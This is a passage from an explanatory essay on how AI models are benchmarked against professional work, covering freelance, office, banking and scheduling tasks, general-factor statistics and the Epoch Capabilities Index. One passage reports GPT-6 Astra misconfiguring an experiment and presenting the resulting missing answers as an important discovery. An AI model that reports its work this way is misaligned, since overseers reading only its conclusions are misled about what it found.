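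GDPval also has a small flaw that helps the models. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are written from the standpoint of a date now in the past. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it had not happened yet, but an agent with web access can look up what happened.

Neither score estimates how much paid work AI can do. Such an estimate would have to weight each kind of task by how much of it people do, and include tasks from the jobs that both tests leave out.

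### Banking, law and accounting

The company Mercor built the APEX-Agents benchmark from work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It has 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each on average. In one, the agent must work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a property investment trust. In another, it must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law.

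The agent gets far more material than it needs. The files for the data-breach task include papers about a different client and the privacy laws of other countries, so the agent also has to find the relevant documents. This is closer to office work than a task that supplies only the relevant files, though Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic the invented clutter is. Mercor also had the tasks revised to make them harder for models, which may have made them less typical of work in the professions.

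An AI model marks the answers against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. This is more reliable than having AI judge a ring or a bathroom, because most answers are text and the model can check each fact separately.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where tasks come from** | Mostly past freelance projects | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote them | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them |
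| **How complete the brief is** | Includes everything necessary | Clear instructions; often needs web research | Includes everything necessary, among irrelevant files |
| **Who judges** | Three people | At least two experts | An AI model with a checklist |
| **What counts as success** | As good as the professional's work, and a client would accept it | An expert prefers it to the professional's work or calls a tie | The answer contains the required facts |
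| **Best score** | 41.3% (November 2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |

The best APEX-Agents score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, each with a margin of error of about five points. Mercor has revised the test in the meantime, so changes in the tasks may explain some of the rise. The GDPval score in the table is several model generations old, and today's models would probably do better.

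Mercor has a separate test for a single occupation, APEX-Accounting, in which agents complete long accounting tasks using accounting software, spreadsheets and PDF documents. Opus 5.5 leads its ranking. Accounting is a fairer test of the sceptical argument than circuit design, because almost every business has to do it and people don't think of it as requiring genius.

### Operating office software

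Other tests measure a skill that many jobs require rather than a finished piece of work. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent has to carry out tasks on a working desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes.

In November, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1 of the test. Astra scored 79.5% in the same comparison, seven points above its September result, so the two versions, or the ways the companies ran them, differ. All these scores include partial credit and come from the part of the test that runs offline, so they overstate how often an agent finishes a job on the live internet without help.

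Zapier, whose software passes information between business applications, made AutomationBench to test agents on routine office processes, such as adding a new customer's details to a mailing list. Astra set a record of 41.4% in September, followed in OpenAI's comparison by Fable 5.1 with 31.4% and Opus 5 with 26.9%.

OpenAI and Zapier report different scores on this test for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives 18.1%, while Zapier's announcement, reposted in eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, gives 28.8%. Astra's score is more than double OpenAI's figure but less than 50% higher than Zapier's. Astra still failed more than half the time at the sort of routine work that sceptics have in mind.

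### Why a high score is not a whole job

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents is that their tasks are too self-contained. An agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee asks what the client wants, shows a draft and revises it after feedback. Employees also know things about the company that aren't in the brief, such as its strategy or which rules it enforces. A complete brief is more realistic for freelance projects, because freelancers usually know little about the client's business.

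They expect agents that score highly to change jobs before eliminating them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents.

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried agents on three pieces of his own work to get closer to a real job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and counted it as a success only if he would use the result. He argued that benchmark designers prefer tidy tasks because they need to run tests often and score them quickly. He thought this preference was why models had matched experts on GDPval with little visible effect on the economy.

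| Task | What happened in February 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Analyse survey data and write an article about it | After about forty comments, Ho would still rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent struggled to copy and paste; another copied the main text and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

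The third task normally took Ho about two hours, and he called most of it "boring grunt work". He found writing the article easier than rebuilding the website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn it.

Ho alone judged the three tasks, and he chose them partly because he expected AI to find them difficult. Even so, they exposed kinds of failure that a benchmark with clearly specified tasks would miss. Ho also warned against assuming that AI will replace him once it can do all three. For example, if a model learns to write good questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the hard part of the job becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

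Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

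Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in, so a score of 65% did not mean that the models had completed 65% of the tasks. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 designed a far too cluttered chart even after seeing many of Epoch AI's graphics.

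Astra made its most serious mistake in a trial experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusions might not have noticed the mistake.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). This is compatible with Fable 5.2 matching professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects, because the tasks are different and Epoch AI's include gathering the background that a freelance brief supplies.

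Epoch AI had also planned to include making basic charts in the October test, but removed the task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps a test difficult, but it leaves only tasks that AI still fails, so low scores can hide how much of the job AI can already do.

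## Do AI abilities rise together across different tasks?

General-purpose models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, and newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. A single number can therefore capture most of the differences between models. That number is a fair guide to which of two models will do better at a task, but it doesn't reliably show whether either can do the task at all, partly because some things that are easy for people are hard for models.

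If AI abilities rise together, forecasters can treat the Riemann proof as some evidence that models will soon be better at drawing up staff schedules, and one bad result as an exception that probably won't last. If each ability rises separately, the proof is evidence only about mathematics, and forecasters have to study every task on its own.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that one underlying ability, *g* or general intelligence, contributes to all of them. If every test has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, person $i$'s score on test $j$ is

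$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the person's general ability, on the same kind of scale, and $\lambda_j$ is the test's *loading*, which measures how much the test depends on that ability. $e_{ij}$ covers luck and skills used only in that test. If the $e_{ij}$ terms are uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one is expected to score 0.72 standard deviations above average on the other.

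A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

A general factor doesn't prove that a single ability exists. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will also correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose two tests each use 60 equally important skills and have 36 of them in common. Their scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6, even if the skills themselves are uncorrelated.

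Researchers have since run the same statistics on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in a different set of results. These shares are higher than the human ones, but that doesn't make models more general than people, because the models in such samples range from small and old to large and new and so vary much more than the adults who sit an intelligence test.

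### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a general factor as a running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The curve is S-shaped because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

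Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles that Chollet devised, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 155, five points above GPT-5, the exponent on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × (155 − 145.4), or about 2.02, and the expected score is $1/(1+e^{-2.02})$, or 88%. On WeirdML, the exponent is about 0.77 and the expected score is 68%. If the model scored only 40% on ARC-AGI, it would have a weakness that its general capability does not explain.

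Such surprises are fairly uncommon. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. The equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers used the same scores to estimate each model's capability.

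The equation is also consistent with one model doing very well on one test and very badly on another. GPT-5.2's strong results on GDPval and very weak ones on the Remote Labor Index are compatible with a single general ability if the freelance projects are much harder for every model. A general factor describes how models compare with each other, so it can be strong even when every model fails the same task.

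Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, from the scores of models that have taken it, so forecasters can't use the index to tell in advance how hard a new task will be. Ho and colleagues add that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them. To predict when models will route large circuit boards, a forecaster can use the index to estimate how fast capability is growing, but needs results on large boards to know how far it has to grow.

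### Correlations and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs to see how similarly they rank models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 between two benchmarks means that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 75% of the time. At 0.79 this rises to about 80%, and for unrelated benchmarks it would be 50%. So a forecaster loses surprisingly little accuracy when moving to a different kind of task, at least among the kinds that Epoch AI included. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes the individual correlations unreliable.

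Another method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to results available in late 2025. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, as would be expected if models differed in a general ability.

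The next component was only borderline distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents, for example in a simulated company or on a computer desktop, but bad at understanding images and at very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the lowest were all OpenAI's.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their equation's prediction errors. Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

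The analysis offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, so raising it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to raise them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

If the link between AI abilities is deep, models will get better at ordinary professional tasks such as staff scheduling even if no developer thinks about them. If the link is contingent, models will improve at scheduling when a developer decides it is worth the expense, and progress on obscure tasks may take a long time.

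Claudiness is mild evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, although they might spend the money even if skills transferred well. The best test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If general capability predicted scores on that task, this would be evidence for the deep world. Outsiders struggle to run this test because they don't know what the models were trained on.

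### How many abilities are there?

Studies disagree about how many underlying factors explain the differences in AI models' scores across tasks. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in a sample of 29 models, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in 591 models, but they interpreted it as achievement rather than intelligence because the tests mostly measured learned knowledge.

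Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 sets of reasoning problems. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which tracked the models' size, measured by the number of adjustable values inside them. When Kearns built size into the analysis, the dominant factor disappeared and three major ones took its place:

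- **Simple counting and parsing**, such as working out how many objects a sentence mentions. This ability appears in fairly small models.
- **Reasoning and a feel for meaning**, such as logical deduction or spotting sarcasm. It appears in larger ones.
- **Keeping track of many steps**, such as following objects as people swap them. Mostly the largest models have it.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. The factor can still be useful to a forecaster, because if larger models are better at everything, size may be the cause of a real general ability. Controlling for size would then remove part of what the forecaster wants to measure. All three abilities also grew as models got larger, but at different sizes. Small models would have done well on a test of counting and very badly on one of following a long series of swaps, and that failure would have been a poor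 guide to what larger models could do.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures of AI ability using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They hid some of the models' answers and tested how well each structure predicted whether those answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the structure with a single general ability predicted a higher chance of success for the right one 90% of the time. The structure with a separate ability for each benchmark did so 95% of the time, and adding a general factor to it made almost no difference.

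But the structure with unrelated abilities was the worst at explaining why benchmarks correlate. The structure that combined a general factor with a specific factor for each benchmark did well on both counts. General ability is therefore most useful for predicting performance on a task nobody has tried, and it adds little once a forecaster has direct results on that task.

The choice of tests also affects the kind of factor researchers find. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in 83 models across six areas, including storytelling, and found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation. This factor remained after the analysis removed the effect of abstract reasoning ability. One factor can therefore dominate a set of tests even when there are other abilities the set doesn't cover.

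### Newer models are better at everything

AI abilities could correlate across tasks just because models have improved over time. A sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 includes early models that do badly across tasks and recent models that do well, and Epoch AI gives this as a limitation of its own correlations. Similarly, children's reading ability correlates with their shoe size because both grow with age, but shoe size doesn't predict who reads well among ten-year-olds.

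In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their shared trend over time would make these two benchmarks correlate at $\sqrt{0.47 \times 0.72}$, or about 0.58, even if they had nothing else in common.

Krakauer then removed the trend over time, so that each score measured how good a model was for its age. The largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, so the passage of time explains only part of the general factor.

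Whether to remove the trend depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know whether next year's models will be better at accounting should keep it, because steady improvement across all tasks is what matters for that forecast. To judge whether a model that has just proved a theorem is also better at accounting than its rivals, one should remove the trend.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. He divided models by release date and analysed each group on four benchmarks.

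| Release dates | Models | Share of variation in the largest component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved more on hard mathematics and science than on other tasks. This is plausible, but the data are too limited to support much. With four models and four benchmarks, random scores would produce a largest component of roughly 60% on average. The best models were also close to full marks on some of the benchmarks by then, so the remaining differences were partly noise. Krakauer calls the results provisional. When he kept the older models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, the largest component never fell below 90% on these four benchmarks.

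### Which tasks become benchmarks

All these correlations come from benchmarks, and researchers prefer to build benchmarks from tasks that current models do neither perfectly nor hopelessly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that benchmarks and models have developed together. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers released models that were especially good at them. The ECI began to rise faster at about that time, so some of the acceleration may have come from a change in what the index was measuring.

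The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because it relies on differences between models. In July 2026, none of the language models that Song and colleagues reported on could cleanly route a medium-sized circuit board without the help of a custom agent. If every model scores zero on a task, its scores can't be correlated with scores on other tasks, so an analyst would have had to leave this one out. The evidence for a general factor is therefore most likely to omit the tasks that sceptics care about most.

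Benchmarks may also fail to measure what their names suggest. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test's score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% came with any evidence of their validity. At least 27% took some of their items from whatever data was convenient.

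Choosing test questions for convenience can distort the results in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model performs with larger numbers.

Poor validity can also inflate correlations. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can be difficult for a model to follow. If a chemistry test and a logic test require the same awkward format, models that handle it will do better on both, and the scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to chemistry or logic.

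The ADeLe Team checked 14 benchmarks by comparing the abilities their designers claimed to test with those the questions actually required. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks had a match of zero. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, such as attention and several kinds of knowledge, and rates how much of each a question requires. A model's record on rated questions then helps predict its success on new ones. The abilities stay the same when the sample of models changes, although experts still have to choose them.

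### Easy for people, hard for models

Models could have only one to three abilities and still be jagged, though the same team argues that they can't. In the ECI equation a benchmark can have any difficulty, so a task that every child can do may have a much higher difficulty than one that only professors can do. That order could be the same for every model, and the models would still look very uneven to a person.

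No single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both people and AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern.

In August 2026 researchers therefore extended the ECI from one ability to four and added people as test-takers. They used nine human groups, including average people, skilled generalists, experts in a field and committees of experts. Each benchmark gives its own weight to each ability, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The results at the end of August were:

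| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unclear, because nobody had tested the newest models |

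On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best model scored 94.6%, experts 81.2% and skilled generalists 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers caution that scores on such tests depend more on broad recall across a field than on the ability to do science.

These positions are rough. The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs gave conflicting answers until the researchers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new version of a model tends to improve on the last. Because of the second assumption, the results aren't independent evidence that abilities rise together. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places. Developers have also released stronger models since August. But using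 four abilities gave much better predictions than using one, and the raw scores clearly show the reversal between puzzles and science questions.

People and models can also find different parts of one task hard. Haznitrama and colleagues used a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. People's main difficulty is remembering what they have opened, and 11 volunteers scored about 98% when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures because they failed to use information they had been given. GPT-5 scored 63% in one picture version and 99% when a written description came with the picture.

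The ten models in the study are all now old. Across this test and two others, eight of them showed no sign of doing worse under the conditions people found hard, or showed the opposite pattern. The two exceptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the most capable in the study, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

### Does paid work follow the general factor?

AI abilities partly rise together across tasks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. OpenAI had not published a GDPval score for it, but Brand and Burnham report that it clearly beat GPT-5.2 on an outside version of that test. So one model was probably at or near the top on freelance design, banking and law, and general office documents, even though the best scores ranged from 4% to 74%. We would expect this pattern if a general factor affected performance on tasks of very different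 difficulty.

Later results are less consistent. GPT-6 Astra scored ten points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on routine office processes in September, but the two tied on Epoch AI's own work in October.

The component analysis suggests that office work is not central to the general factor. The benchmarks with the largest weights in the main component were mostly science questions, mathematics, coding and puzzles, while the simulated company and the computer-use tests had their largest weights in Claudiness. In the four-ability analysis, the Remote Labor Index and a test of long software tasks were among the three benchmarks that best defined agentic capabilities. A forecaster interested in paid projects should therefore rely more on progress on long agent tasks than on science exam scores.

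The way a model is connected to its tools can affect whether its general capability shows in its results. GPT-5.4 was much better at routing than its smaller version when both got feedback from the design software, but this lead almost disappeared when neither did. An analyst who saw only the results without feedback might have concluded that routing is unrelated to general ability.

These analyses don't cover much ordinary work. None of the benchmarks they name includes making a hospital roster or routing a circuit board. To find out whether such a task follows the general factor, researchers would have to give it to dozens of models, including weak ones, under the same conditions. That is easy with multiple-choice questions, harder with work that people have to judge, and harder still with a job like the turbine-factory scheduler's, where the test would have to include colleagues for the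 model to talk to.

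## Why can a model prove theorems and still fail at routine work?

A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on vast numbers of attempts without paying anyone to mark them. Much routine work has no such check, and doing it well depends on facts and preferences that nobody has written down. These two differences probably explain most of the gap, though models also struggle with screens, lack data on some trades and don't learn on the job as an employee does. Slow adoption can't explain why models fail tests, though it may explain why firms use them so little.

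djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the old record for a single year was four. Yet in November the best agent still failed 141 of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

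Part of the contrast comes from how people count successes. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000. The papers therefore covered about 9% of the problems it tried, while the best agent passed 41% of the freelance projects. The mathematical problems were far harder, since nobody had ever solved them. But mathematicians can also ignore the failed attempts, and a theorem stays proved. A hospital needs a workable roster every week, so it couldn't use software that produced one only about one week in eleven.

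### Answers that a computer can check

When a program can check answers, developers can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Mathematics suits this method because proof-checking languages such as Lean let a computer verify every step of an argument. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. One was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved the month before the full hypothesis was proved. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result takes nine lines. By comparison, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a model about forty comments on a draft article and still didn't get a version he wanted to publish.

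Some problems are even easier to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems consists of questions for which a program can test any proposed answer. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a laptop can check a candidate in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

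A checker also helps after training, because a model can test its own attempts and discard the bad ones. The models that routed circuit boards did much better when the design software reported their errors.

Models seem to do more than search for objects a computer can check, such as a single counterexample that refutes a conjecture. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

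The harder objection is that models have also improved at work that no program can mark. They matched professionals on the office documents in GDPval, which human experts judge. In place of automatic checking, developers can hire doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and example answers, and they spend billions of dollars on this, according to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Automatic checking is therefore the cheapest way to train an ability, but not the only one.

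If this explanation is right, models should improve first at tasks with a checker, and then at tasks valuable enough for developers to pay experts. Ho's figures for Epoch AI illustrate the incentives. The US has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay makes software about nine times as large a market. Ho expected slower progress in writing because the market is smaller and the work is harder to grade.

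Scheduling includes both theorems and routine work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a fast method for a version of the problem of scheduling jobs on three identical machines. A claim about such a method can be stated precisely enough for a computer to check its proof. Planning a hospital ward's staff roster may be impossible to state that precisely until somebody asks the nurses what they need.

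### Too little data

Another explanation is that training data covers some kinds of work better than others. Mathematicians publish their proofs and programmers publish their code, but experienced circuit board designers seldom publish their reasons for moving a component. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes AI's early arrival in programming to both the structure of code and the large amount of it available for training.

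Mathematics and code have both plenty of data and good checkers, so success there can't show which matters more. Circuit board design is more informative because it has a checker for design rules but few public examples. Agents using a language model with no special training on boards still made large gains on routing in 2026. This suggests that a good checker can make up for a shortage of examples, at least for the part of the job the checker covers.

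The computer scientist Boaz Barak considers a more serious shortage in Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. Students can learn from textbooks, but people in many professions, especially science, have to collect new observations from the world. If models need to do the same, progress will slow to the speed of experiments. As of November 2025, Barak saw no sign of this. He also noted that the best models for programming had been trained on very general data and were often good at other tasks.

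If data is the main obstacle, a model should improve at a trade soon after a developer buys or records enough examples of it, and should stay weak at trades that nobody pays to record. Robotics companies are testing this by collecting examples of people folding laundry and picking up dishes in many different homes. But a person can learn to control an existing robot remotely with very little practice. The data is therefore scarce only for a learner that needs a great deal of it, and its scarcity doesn't explain why models need so much more than people do.

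### Trouble with screens

Much routine work consists of clicking through software, and models have been weak at reading screens and placing a cursor. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Ho reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, which come mostly from programming. If they were 100 times shorter, a model with a five-hour horizon in programming would have a three-minute horizon for visual computer use.

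But both horizons were doubling about twice a year. Closing a 40-fold gap takes 5.3 doublings and closing a 100-fold gap takes 6.6, so at that rate screen work would reach programming's current level in roughly three years. If this explanation is right, clerical work on a computer lags programming by a fairly predictable time and will follow the same path.

In 2025 the best system completed about 42% of the tasks in an early version of OSWorld, each of which took people less than two minutes. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a newer version. Trouble with screens is therefore a weaker explanation for failures today than it was when Ho watched an agent struggle to copy and paste.

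### What the brief leaves out

A theorem's statement includes everything needed to judge the proof, but instructions at work rarely include everything needed to judge the result. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that it may be unclear which task needs doing, goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Tests of AI mostly use tasks without these problems.

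Barak calls the resulting loss of performance a "messiness tax". He thinks it may make models less able on real work without making them improve more slowly. Suppose a model can handle benchmark tasks of length $h$, with $h$ doubling every $T$ months, but real tasks only a fraction $c$ as long. Real work then lags behind the benchmark by

$$T \log_2 \frac{1}{c}$$

With Barak's rough doubling time of six months and an invented tax of $c = 1/8$, the lag stays at 18 months. If the horizon on real work doubled only once a year, the eightfold gap would grow to 64-fold in three years. A forecaster would need to know which is happening, and Barak says the question is open.

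In Epoch AI's trials on its own work, models did best on clearly defined tasks, which is good evidence that unstated requirements matter. The trials don't show how much they matter, because the poorly defined tasks also needed more judgment. A cleaner test would give an agent the same job twice, once with the usual brief and once with every relevant fact written out. If missing information is the main problem, the agent should do much better with the full brief, and agents' work should improve sharply as they get better at asking questions.

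### Learning on the job

New employees don't know the unstated requirements either, but they learn them on the job. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. It can use notes or earlier messages, but it doesn't build up skill over months of work.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers this the main obstacle. In June 2025 he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce the show (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He concluded that large companies were holding back from using the models because it is hard to get normal humanlike labour out of them, not because their managers were old-fashioned.

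In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel turned this into an argument about how AI companies train their models. The companies were buying practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that general intelligence isn't close if they won't. He added that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

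Patel illustrated the point with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel thought this missed what makes the biologist valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a training program for every one of the many small tasks each worker has, which change from day to day.

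Patel considered two replies. One is that companies only need to train an excellent AI researcher, which will work out how to make models learn. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He also asked why companies were teaching models to make PowerPoint slides if that were the plan.

The other is that it's more efficient to teach a model a skill once, during training, than to have every copy learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers. But he thought people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company, where training in advance can't help.

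A stronger reply to the dilemma is that AI companies need customers now. A company that expected models to learn on the job in three years would still want to sell a good spreadsheet assistant in the meantime, so its training plans are weak evidence of what it expects in the longer term. Training on many kinds of software might also teach a model to pick up unfamiliar software quickly, which would make the training a step towards general learning.

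Learning also isn't the limiting factor in every task. A model that can't read a floor plan will fail on its first day even if it could improve by the hundredth. Coding agents became much more useful when engineers built better harnesses for them, even though learning on the job remained unsolved.

Spending on specialised training data, such as practice in Excel, is evidence against the idea that skills carry over freely from one task to another. But the argument doesn't prove that general AI is far off. Patel himself expected general AI within a decade or two, and human-level learning on the job in perhaps five to ten years.

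The forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes a more direct test in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. She would measure how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulations, carries over to messier tasks such as booking flights. Outsiders would also need to know the model's training data for this test.

### Why people still write their own email

Models can write a decent email in seconds, yet people still write their own. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI asked why this work had not disappeared even though METR put the best model's time horizon at about an hour, far longer than most emails take to write.

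One answer is that the time horizon was measured mostly on software tasks and may be very different for other work. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days.

Another is that half the time isn't good enough. METR's horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes when it required success 80% of the time. A simple curve that matches both figures gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ as

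$$p = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}$$

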